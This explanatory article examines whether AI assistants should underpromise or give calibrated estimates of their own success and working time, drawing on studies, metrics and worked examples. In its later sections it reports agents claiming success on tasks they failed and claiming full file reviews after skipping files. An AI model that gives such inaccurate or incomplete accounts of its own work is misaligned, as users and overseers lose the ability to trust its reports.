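# Should AI assistants underpromise or give calibrated estimates of their own task success?

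## What an assistant's estimate of its own success is

A self-estimate is an AI assistant's statement of how likely it is to succeed at a task, how accurate its result will be, or how long the work will take. For example, a software engineer might ask a coding agent (an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs tests by itself) whether it can fix a bug in a login service, and by when. The agent answers that it has about a 70% chance and needs twenty minutes. She will use that answer to decide whether to hand over the bug or fix it herself, and she may tell her manager that customers can log in again by noon.

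The agent could give her its actual estimate, or a deliberately worse one so that the result will probably come as good news.

Success, accuracy and time are different quantities. Success is a yes or no for the whole task: the bug is gone or it isn't. Accuracy is the share of the work that is right, which suits jobs with many small judgments in them. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, worked with an assistant that spots meeting requests in email, and one of their designs showed users its expected accuracy before they started. Time is a length, so nobody can score "twenty minutes" as simply true or false, and it needs measures of its own. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, put the plain question "How long will it take you to complete this task" to several agents and compared the answers with the time that separate runs took. (Most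 of the answers were too high.)

An assistant can also give its estimate before, during or after the work, and the user does something different with it each time. Beforehand she decides whether to spend the money. Midway she decides whether to stop the agent or step in, and at the end she decides how hard to check the result. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, follow one login bug through all of this. The model put the chance of a fix at 72% before anyone had written code, at 78% partway through, and at 92% once the patch was there to read. With instructions to hunt for flaws, it still gave 85%. The patch failed. (A fresh copy of the model gave each estimate, so the "self" in a self-estimate is the model and not one particular run of it.)

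That story alone doesn't show that 72% was a bad estimate, because something with a 72% chance of happening should fail to happen about 28 times in 100. To judge an agent's estimates, one has to compare many of them with the outcomes.

### Underpromising and its lookalikes

An assistant underpromises when it deliberately gives a worse estimate than it believes, so that the result will probably beat the estimate. For example, it might say it has a 50% chance of success when it believes the chance is 80%, or say a task will take an hour when it expects to need twenty minutes.

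The definition of underpromising compares the statement with the speaker's belief, not with the outcome. Researchers have found that coding agents mostly overestimate their chances of success. If a developer retrains such an agent so that it expects 60% where it used to expect 90%, and it says 60%, it has become more accurate. It isn't underpromising, because it still reports what it expects. Much of the support for making AI "more modest" is probably support for this kind of correction, which neither side opposes.

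A model can also give low numbers because it underestimates its own chance of success. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict which trivia questions it could answer, then tested the same predictor on completing a passage of a story. Nearly all the predictions were low, and they matched the real success rate very poorly. This underconfidence was accidental. The remedy is to make the model's estimate more accurate, which the researchers largely did by adding examples of the new task to the training. Telling the model to be more frank would not have helped, because the low numbers were already its actual estimates.

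How cautiously an agent acts is also separate from how it estimates its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one, and the researchers picked the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back to accepting about half the contracts, as many as an agent with perfect foresight would take. Its stated chances of success fell much less and stayed too high. An agent can also run extra tests and ask permission before deleting anything, yet still report a 90% chance of success if that is its estimate.

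OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, accepts an admission of ignorance when the ignorance is real. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin". A hash is a kind of fingerprint of a text, and the assistant can't produce it without a tool or a memorised copy, so "I'm not sure" is a good answer. Giving the correct hash but introducing it with "If I remember correctly" counts as a minor issue, because the hedge is needless. In another example, the user poses a hard competition problem in mathematics, and "This question is too hard for me" counts as a violation because the assistant should attempt the problem.

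By default, OpenAI also wants the assistant to express such doubts in ordinary words ("I think", "I'm not sure") and to give percentages only when someone asks. Most of the research uses percentages because they make measuring easier.

### Ten bugs, four ways of estimating

Say the agent takes on ten bugs and fixes six. Its base rate, the share of a set of tasks on which it succeeds, is 60%. Before starting, it reads the bug reports and estimates an 80% chance of fixing each of the five bugs that look easy and a 40% chance for each of the five that look hard. It then fixes four of the easy ones and two of the hard ones.

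These estimates are perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the success rates. The agent fixed 80% of the bugs it gave an 80% chance and 40% of those it gave a 40% chance. The match is exact because the example was constructed that way; with ten real tasks, chance variation would be too large to judge calibration. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping the estimates into bands, finding the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the share of tasks that succeeded, and averaging the gaps. Here both gaps are zero, so the error is zero.

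Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which can be calculated by counting pairs. Pairing each of the 6 bugs the agent fixed with each of the 4 it didn't gives 24 pairs. The fixed bug had the higher estimate in 12 pairs, the unfixed bug had it in 2, and the estimates tied in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

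The Brier score takes in both qualities at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *c*, where *c* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *c*)²

A lower score is better. A bug given an 80% chance of being fixed adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is fixed and 0.64 if it isn't. A bug given a 40% chance adds 0.36 if it is fixed and 0.16 if it isn't. The ten bugs add up to 2.0, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.20.

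An agent that doesn't read the bug reports can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it knows from past work that it fixes six bugs in ten, so it says 60% every time. All ten estimates fall in one band, and 60% of those attempts succeed. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, and its estimates don't help an engineer decide which bugs to hand over. Calibration alone is therefore a poor goal, and a developer who reports only a low calibration error leaves out how well the estimates separate successes from failures.

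The last two agents are an underpromiser and an overclaimer. The underpromiser privately holds the good estimates, 80% and 40%, but subtracts 30 percentage points from each before reporting it. The overclaimer reports 90% for every task.

| What the agent states | Average estimate minus base rate | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five bugs, 40% for five | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
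| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 50% for five, 10% for five (underpromising) | −30 points | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 90% for all ten | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The underpromiser subtracts the same amount from every estimate, so its ranking of the bugs is unchanged, but its Brier score is worse than that of the agent that never read the reports. The expected calibration error is 0.30 for both the underpromiser and the overclaimer because it ignores the direction of the gap. The signed figure in the second column shows the direction. Kaddour and colleagues use this figure to measure overconfidence, and a negative value indicates underconfidence.

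Real data also show the difference between shifting all the estimates and telling the tasks apart. When Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing agents to look for bugs in a patch, the estimates dropped. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that didn't, so the instruction lowered them without helping the model tell the two apart. Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18 points respectively, which looks like real detection, though on a hundred tasks a gap of that size could still be chance.

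### Where the question came from

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three models of the time on question answering. They asked whether the models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities assigned to answers matched how often those answers were correct, and concluded with "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found more hopeful results with larger models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Their eventual goal was honest AI systems, which they reasoned must first be able to recognise what they do and don't know. They defined two quantities. P(True) is the probability the model gives that its answer is true, after it has written the answer and been shown it again as a "proposed answer". P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will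 answer correctly, predicted from the question alone. To train this prediction, the researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained an extra output on the model to predict the fraction of right answers. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target for that question was two in three.

On new trivia questions this worked well, with an AUROC of 0.864 and good calibration. The estimates also changed when the model was given relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%, but this rose to 78% when it was also given an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The estimates were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. On arithmetic, the predictor trained only on trivia ranked the problems very well (AUROC 0.928) but had a Brier score of 0.194, which fell to 0.042 when the training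 also included arithmetic and other tasks. On the story passages, the trivia-only predictor had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

P(IK) may mostly measure how hard a question is for anyone, rather than what a particular model knows. The researchers considered this possibility and compared two models of equal size, trained on different data, on trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. One model gave an average P(IK) of 46% to the questions only it got right and 41% to those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 48% and 41%. The gap of about six points shows some self-knowledge, but most of the estimate may well be a judgment about the question.

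Later work extended the idea from questions to tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting programming tasks, and again after each step of longer ones. Kaddour and colleagues replaced "I know" with "I succeed", meaning the probability that an agent running on a given model completes a given task, given the information available when someone asks. Naming the capital of France only requires knowing the fact, but fixing a bug takes many searches, edits and tests. Any of these can go wrong, so the agent has to predict how it will handle them all.

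### The case for a low number and the case for a frank one

People who favour underpromising argue that disappointing someone does more harm than pleasantly surprising them does good. Underpromising is familiar workplace advice. SSW's *Do you underpromise and overdeliver?*, a page of advice from a software company, describes the silence in a meeting when the boss has come to see features that aren't finished, and the loss of trust that follows. Research supports at least half of the argument. In experiments by Nicholas Epley and Ayelet Gneezy, summarised by Chicago Booth, breaking a promise did harm and exceeding one brought little benefit. Gneezy adds in a Time article that people are happier when a result beats an expectation than when it only meets one, but that exceeding a promise brings no such bonus. The case for underpromising therefore depends on whether listeners take the assistant's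 estimate as a forecast or as a commitment. The argument is still sensible, because nobody can remove the uncertainty in a hard task, so the assistant's maker has to choose which way to err, and overestimating makes people angrier than underestimating.

On the other side, supporters of calibrated estimates start from what an estimate is for. Conversable Economist (2026) reprinted a plea on behalf of mathematicians, which argues that AI tools are less useful because they give no good indication of how sure they are of an answer, and that tentative ideas are welcome if flagged as such. AI companies have written down similar norms. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its models to have, rules out conveying a belief with more *or less* confidence than the model has. OpenAI asks its assistant to be forthright about its confidence and capabilities,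 and to voice uncertainty whenever that should change what the user does. An August 2026 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The agent's estimates for the ten bugs affect how much time the engineer saves. Suppose a fix by the agent saves her an hour, and a failed attempt wastes two because she has to read the bad patch, undo it and start again. Handing over a bug then saves her time on average only if its chance of success is above two in three. With the frank estimates, she hands over the five bugs at 80%, gets four fixes and one failure, and saves two hours overall. With the underpromiser's estimates, she sees nothing above 50% and hands over nothing, so she is never disappointed but saves no time. The overclaimer's estimates lead her to hand over all ten, and she loses two hours overall.

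All of that assumes she has a choice about handing over the bugs. If she will hand them over whatever the agent says, the hours are the same under every policy and the estimate affects only her mood. Underpromising looks best in this case, but the advantage may not last. After a few months with the same agent, she will notice that it fixes 80% of the bugs it rates at 50%. She will start adding the thirty points back, which will give her an accurate estimate and end the pleasant surprises.

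## How well models predict whether they will succeed

The agent in the ten-bug example estimated its own success rate accurately and could partly distinguish easy bugs from hard ones. Real models are worse at both. In most experiments they overestimate how often they will succeed, and their estimates separate successes from failures only somewhat better than chance. Most of these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, and the few results on newer models are mixed.

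### Before the work starts

In a study reported in December 2025, Barkan and colleagues gave models 1,140 short Python problems and asked them to estimate, as a percentage, how likely they were to solve each one. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". In a separate session, the model then got one attempt at each problem. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, so that they could not work out the whole solution before giving an estimate.

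Despite the warning, every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate. Most could rank the problems better than chance. Claude was the only family whose predictions improved with capability. Each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, and ranking tended to improve too, although most Claude models still ranked the problems worse than several GPT and Llama models did.

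Those were small, self-contained problems. Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software changes that on average touch 107 lines in four files. Before any coding, a copy of the model could read the code base but couldn't run or change anything. GPT-5.2-Codex put its chances at 70% on average and succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 said 64% and succeeded on 27%. Gemini 3 Pro said 99% and succeeded on 22%, and a model that says 99% nearly every time has no room left to rank anything. Its AUROC was 0.53, against 0.62 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude. (With only a hundred tasks these are rough figures. The 95% interval for GPT ran from 0.50 to 0.75.)

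Models seem to lower their predictions when tasks get harder, but not by enough. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compares small models with the larger GLM-5.2 on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B had the largest gaps, at 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder set, but its success rate fell further. *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern across the literature, with smaller models overconfident on nearly all tasks and larger ones mainly on difficult tasks.

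Models predict their success especially poorly on tasks that combine several skills. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark from April, Wang (2026) tested 16 mostly open-weight models on 112 questions that each required knowledge from two of eight domains. Every model had average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54%. One plausible reason is that models estimate their chance of getting one part right rather than the whole task. A model with an 80% chance on each of two independent parts has only a 64% chance of getting both right, so an answer of "80%" would be too high. The same mistake would produce a larger overestimate on a coding task, which has many more than two parts.

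Wang also presents a "MIRROR gap" as evidence of overconfidence, but this evidence is much weaker. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. An absolute difference can't be negative, so the positive gaps for all 16 models don't show whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

### Declining a job without lowering the estimate

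A model that overstates its chance of success does not necessarily act recklessly. The clearest evidence is the nine-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which the model won or lost a dollar on each job it accepted.

The researchers built the series from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine contracts of these two kinds. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether its code had passed and saw its running total. The researchers instructed it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

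Since half the contracts are solvable, the expected profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, declines every contract, or decides by coin flip. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as it had at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut back to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more over time. But these models barely improved at predicting which contracts they could complete, and Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve at all. Sonnet 3.5 could already rank the contracts to some extent by how likely it was to succeed, and this ability began to raise its profit when it stopped accepting nearly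 all of them.

Its stated chances of success barely fell, which Barkan and colleagues explain with a threshold. Each model behaved quite consistently as if it had a cut-off, accepting contracts it rated above that level and declining those below. If all you care about is the average number of dollars, your cut-off should be 50%. The models' behaviour fitted a higher one, which is what economists call risk aversion. At the cut-off *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

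*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *w* is the money earned so far, and *u*(*w*) is the value the model's choices imply for that amount. As a hypothetical example, a model that has earned nothing yet might have a cut-off of 75%. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 gives 0.75 + 0.25 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −3, which means that losing a dollar counts three times as much as winning one.

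Suppose this model rates most contracts between 76% and 84% and accepts them all. After a few failures, its estimates drop by ten points, to between 66% and 74%, and it declines them all. Its behaviour has completely changed, but it still estimates about a 70% chance of success on contracts when it can complete only half of them.

Anyone who wants "a more cautious assistant" should therefore say whether they want it to attempt fewer tasks or to give lower estimates of its success. If an engineer worries that the agent takes on hopeless bugs, the developer can raise the cut-off for attempting a bug without changing the agent's estimates. If she uses those estimates to decide for herself which bugs it should attempt, she sets the cut-off, and a more cautious agent helps her only if its estimates are accurate.

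Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated estimates predict their decisions well, and took this as support for the view that models report their confidence reliably. It is some support, but the experiment can't show whether the estimates are exaggerated. Suppose a model in some sense expected a 50% chance of success whenever it stated 75%, and accepted any contract where it expected a better than even chance. It would accept exactly the same contracts as a model that meant 75% and was risk averse.

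The choice of contracts also limits what the result shows. Every model could solve the same contracts and none could solve the rest, so a model that judged only how hard a problem is for AI in general would do as well as one that knew its own particular strengths.

Wang tried to get models to act on self-knowledge by giving them their own scores for each domain. The models worked on 597 two-part tasks and could go ahead alone, use a tool or pass the work to a person. Wang counted how often a model went ahead alone in one of its weak domains and got the answer wrong. The rate was 60% with no information and 60.5% with the scores. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores lowered it to 51%. That may explain why some models learned from the contracts, since Barkan's prompt also told them explicitly what to do with a record of failure.

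When an outside program took the decision away from the model and rerouted work in the model's weak domains, the rate fell to 14%. Part of that drop is automatic, because a model can't fail at work it never gets. The whole system's accuracy is a fairer measure, and it rose from 37% to 47.5% with a helper that was right about half the time. In 39% of the reroutings, the model would not have failed if left alone.

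### Partway through a task

Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's estimate of its own success to improve as it learned more from reading the code and running tests. They ran ten models on 499 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified and allowed up to 70 tool calls on each issue, where a tool call is one command or short program that the agent runs. They asked for a new estimate after every call, and told each model in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it fixed the issue.

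Most of the models' estimates didn't improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models got better at ranking issues over the first few steps, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would go on to fix. Their confidence then slowly rose on the other issues too, and their ranking ended up worse than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking as they worked. Reasoning models, which the researchers had expected to do best, did no better than the rest and sometimes did worse.

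Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. They collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the agent's steps, and the average estimate fell over the run for all three models.

| Model | Estimate at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

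Claude Opus 4.5 went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. If you only watched the average, you would think it had become roughly accurate somewhere around the middle. But its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52 over the same stretch. Its estimates dropped by 46 points on the tasks it went on to solve and by 38 points on the tasks it failed, so if anything it lost more confidence when things were going well. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally in both cases. An engineer who used either model's growing doubt to decide which runs to stop would have thrown away good and bad ones almost indiscriminately. (Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its estimates were still 45 points too high at the end.)

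Nothing suggests that Opus 4.5 was underpromising at the last checkpoint. Estimates that are low on average but don't rank tasks by their likelihood of success are still bad estimates, even if users would more often be pleasantly surprised by the results.

Several differences could explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. The models were different, and Kaddour's tasks were harder. The questions also differed. Barkan's agents reported on their own work after each command, while Kaddour's prompt was to evaluate the agent's progress and included signs of confusion as something to consider. I think the difference in prompts is a likely cause.

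Even when a model's mid-task estimates rank successful runs above failing ones, they may be less impressive than they look, because failing attempts tend to run longer and a step count alone can provide much of the same forecast. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) compares a small Qwen model's confidence with a predictor that only counts steps, treating later steps as less promising. Among attempts at the same simulated household chore, the step counter reached an AUROC of 0.75 and the model's confidence reached 0.65.

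### After the work is done

Models were overconfident even when judging finished patches. Kaddour and colleagues gave another copy of the model the task, the patch and the modified code, and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. The estimated and actual rates were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

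All three models ranked the tasks slightly less accurately than they had before any code existed, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction, which hints at a real effect. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Beforehand, the model gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of a setting in the underlying Chromium code. After reading a tidy-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Finished work may look convincing enough to distract the model from what made the task hard.

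Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. An engineer relying on these agents would therefore be far more likely to trust a broken patch than to discard a good one. This is probably the best evidence in favour of lowering the estimates, but the same reduction would apply to good patches and lead her to discard more of them.

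To test whether models favour their own work, the researchers had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. The judges were overconfident in every combination. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. A second opinion from another company's model didn't help much either. Before the work began, all three models put the chance of success on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and they were right on only 13% of those.

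People are overconfident too. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared them with chatbots on five tests between late 2023 and March 2025. The tests were predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, guessing what sketches showed, and two trivia games. In the last three, people and chatbots estimated their total score before and after playing.

In the sketch game, people predicted that they would guess 13.1 of 20 sketches correctly on average, got 12.4 right, and afterwards estimated that they had got 12.9. ChatGPT-4 predicted 13.2 and got 12.5 right, but afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted 10, got fewer than one right, and afterwards estimated 14.4. Trent Cash compared Gemini to "that friend who swears they're great at pool but never makes a shot", as Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon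 University's account of the research.

According to that account, only the humans also seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, but the full results are more mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates became more accurate after both trivia games. In the first game, people's predictions were about right, but afterwards they underestimated their scores. They answered 11.5 of 22 two-choice questions correctly but thought they had answered 9.7, below the 11 expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was underconfident throughout. It predicted 14.1, scored 16.2, and afterwards estimated 15.1.

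Neither the people nor the chatbots were good at ranking the trivia questions by how likely their answers were to be correct. The people's AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.52 in the two games, and the best chatbot result was Sonnet 3.5's 0.65 in the first. Being as well calibrated as an ordinary person answering trivia would be a low bar for an assistant.

In everyday use, most people never ask for a percentage and just read the agent's closing message, which may say only that the job is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such messages with what had changed in simulated customer-service systems. When only the agent could act on the system, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the cases they had failed. In a telecom setting where the customer also had to carry out steps, the rate was 3%, perhaps because a customer checking their own phone notices that it still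 doesn't work.

The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review every file in a set. The models skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the model either claimed a full review in its final report or didn't mention the skipped files. An agent doesn't need to forecast anything to report this accurately, since its session records which files it opened. Giving a more modest estimate before the task would not prevent these false reports.

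### Newer models, and what a blanket discount can do

The most recent figures come from preliminary studies that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko published in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their own scores by about 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. (Their main experiments cover still newer models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but those concern time and not success.)

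Opus 5 may appear to underestimate itself simply because it succeeds so often. In the same series of studies, it scored 96.8% on average at rebuilding programs from scratch. At that level, it can overestimate its score by at most about three points but underestimate it by far more, so almost any noise in its estimates will make it look underconfident. Noise will make a model that solves 22% of its tasks look overconfident, because it has more room to overestimate. A model's apparent tendency to overestimate or underestimate itself is therefore probably due in part to the difficulty of the test.

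In the simplest version of underpromising, the developer takes a fixed number of points off every estimate. The best fixed discount is the average overestimate, and subtracting it lowers the Brier score, where lower is better, by exactly the square of that average. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished patches were 39 points too high before rounding, so the best fixed discount improves its score by 0.39², or about 0.15. The table applies this to the post-task estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected. For comparison, its last column gives the score, *b* × (1 − *b*), of an agent that ignores the task and always states its base rate *b*.

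| Model | Brier score as stated | After the best fixed discount | Always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The discount helps a lot by removing the average overconfidence, and people who want lower numbers from these models are right that lower numbers would be more accurate. But even with the discount, all three models score worse than an agent that never looked at the patch. (Reporting discounted estimates below zero as 0% would narrow the gap a little.) Estimates made before the work do better. With the best discount for each model, GPT's estimates score 0.21 and Claude's score 0.20, which is level with or slightly better than the base rate.

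The discount can't do more than this because it leaves the order of the tasks unchanged, as with the underpromiser's ten bugs. If the agent gave a broken patch 85% and a working one 75%, the discount lowers those estimates to 46% and 36%, and the engineer still picks the wrong patch. To rank the patches correctly, the model needs information it isn't using, which might come from a prompt that tells it to look for bugs or from reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence.

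Finding the right discount is also hard. To know how far off the model is, the developer needs a record of past estimates and outcomes, which would also reveal the base rate. The right discount also depends on the model and on when it makes the estimate. Kaddour's three models overestimated their success by 39, 55 and 34 points after the work, but Claude Opus 4.5 underestimated its success by 10 points when it was three-quarters of the way through. A developer who fitted a 20-point discount to Opus 4.8 and kept it for Opus 5 would have an assistant that usually rated its work more than 30 points too low.

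## How well models predict how long they will take

In the experiments so far, the models that overstate their chances of success mostly overstate their working time too, probably because they lack information about their own speed. The engineer with the broken login service may hear that a fix will take fifteen minutes and get it in six. Underpromising aims for this kind of pleasant surprise, but here it seems to be accidental.

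### Forecasts against the stopwatch

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko built AgentTime (October 2026) from 222 tasks in 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to training a small language model. Three agents estimated how many minutes each task would take them and, in separate sessions, did the task with no time limit.

| Model | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too high | Typical miss | Average bias |
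|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× | about 3× too long |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× | 1.4× too long |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× | 1.3× too long |

The typical miss is the geometric mean, across the tasks, of the factor by which each forecast is too high or too low. A forecast of 30 minutes for a 10-minute job misses by a factor of 3, and so does a forecast of 10 minutes for a 30-minute job. Those two errors cancel out in the average bias.

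Sol fairly consistently overestimates how long it will take, while Fable and Astra miss by a lot in both directions and overestimate only slightly on balance. Dividing every forecast by a fixed number could therefore help Sol a lot, but not the other two. This correction can shrink a model's typical miss by at most the factor used. Fable's typical miss would still be at least a factor of 2 after dividing by 1.3, as would Astra's after dividing by 1.4.

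Part of each miss is luck, because the agents did each task only once and the same task doesn't always take the same time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt each of 500 real software issues four times and counted tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and users pay for. The most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. If running times vary that much too, a forecast in the middle of the range would be off by a factor of about 1.4 at most, so luck can't explain most of a 2.6-fold miss.

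Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also checked whether forecasts keep pace with the length of the task, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms:

log *F* = α + β log *T*

Here *F* is the forecast, *T* is the actual time, and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. Sol's slope was 0.89, so its forecast would be about 7.8 times as long (10^0.89). For example, if Sol forecast 18 minutes for a 6-minute task, it would forecast about 140 minutes for a one-hour task. The first forecast is 3 times the actual time, and the second is about 2.3 times. Fable's slope was also 0.89 and Astra's was 1.12, so all three were close to 1.

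Those slopes somewhat overstate how well the models predict. The 222 tasks are so varied that a model can get a fairly good slope by distinguishing quiz questions from programming projects. A preliminary study used only one kind of task, which was to rebuild a program given only its compiled version and documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every program. Their slopes were 0.24 and 0.19, so when a program took ten times as long to rebuild, their forecasts were only 1.7 and 1.5 times as long, respectively.

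Opus 4.8 happened to need 85 minutes on average, which made its forecasts look good. GPT-5.5 needed 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were about four times too long. Neither model knew much about the particular program in front of it. Opus 4.8 was in the position of the agent that gives every bug a 60% chance and is right on average. In a later round with Opus 5 and Sol, letting the models read the documentation and try out the program first didn't make their forecasts reliably better. (Sol's just got longer.)

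Giving up early doesn't explain why the agents finish sooner than they predict. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (August 2026), a post on an earlier stage of the same project, reports that among runs scoring at least 95%, Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9. These overestimates were at least as large as those in the full set of runs.

### Jobs that take seconds

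The errors can be larger on very short tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave models 68 small tasks, such as writing a haiku or debugging a function, most of which a commercial model finishes in well under a minute. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of 4 to 7 times, covers only those two models. Two small open models underestimated, with medians at 55% and 78% of the actual time, and their estimates had no clear relation to how long the tasks took.

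Garikaparthi then asked models which of two jobs would take longer. They were nearly always right about random pairs, so the paper concentrates on 26 pairs chosen to be difficult. In 11 of these, the job that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right. That result is less bad than it sounds, because the pairs were chosen to mislead and in four of the 11 the two times differ by less than a second. But it suggests that GPT-5 judges how long a job will take by how hard it looks.

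### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Models err in the opposite direction when they forecast tokens instead of minutes. Bai and colleagues had each agent look through the code and forecast its token use before attempting a fix. All eight models usually forecast too few tokens, and the best correlation between forecast and actual use was only 0.39. The forecasts were furthest off for the tokens an agent reads. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, so this total can reach millions, and the forecasts were far below that.

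In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs, replayed them step by step, and at each step asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. They tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need web searches, software issues, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were more often too low than too high.

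On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their answer only in the last fifth of the run. These late warnings would still have been useful, since stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also raised the most false alarms, at 6.6% of the checks on runs that later succeeded.

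An engineer could therefore get a time estimate that is too long and a cost estimate that is too low for fixing the same bug. If she planned around both, the fix would finish earlier than she expected but go over budget.

### Where the extra minutes come from

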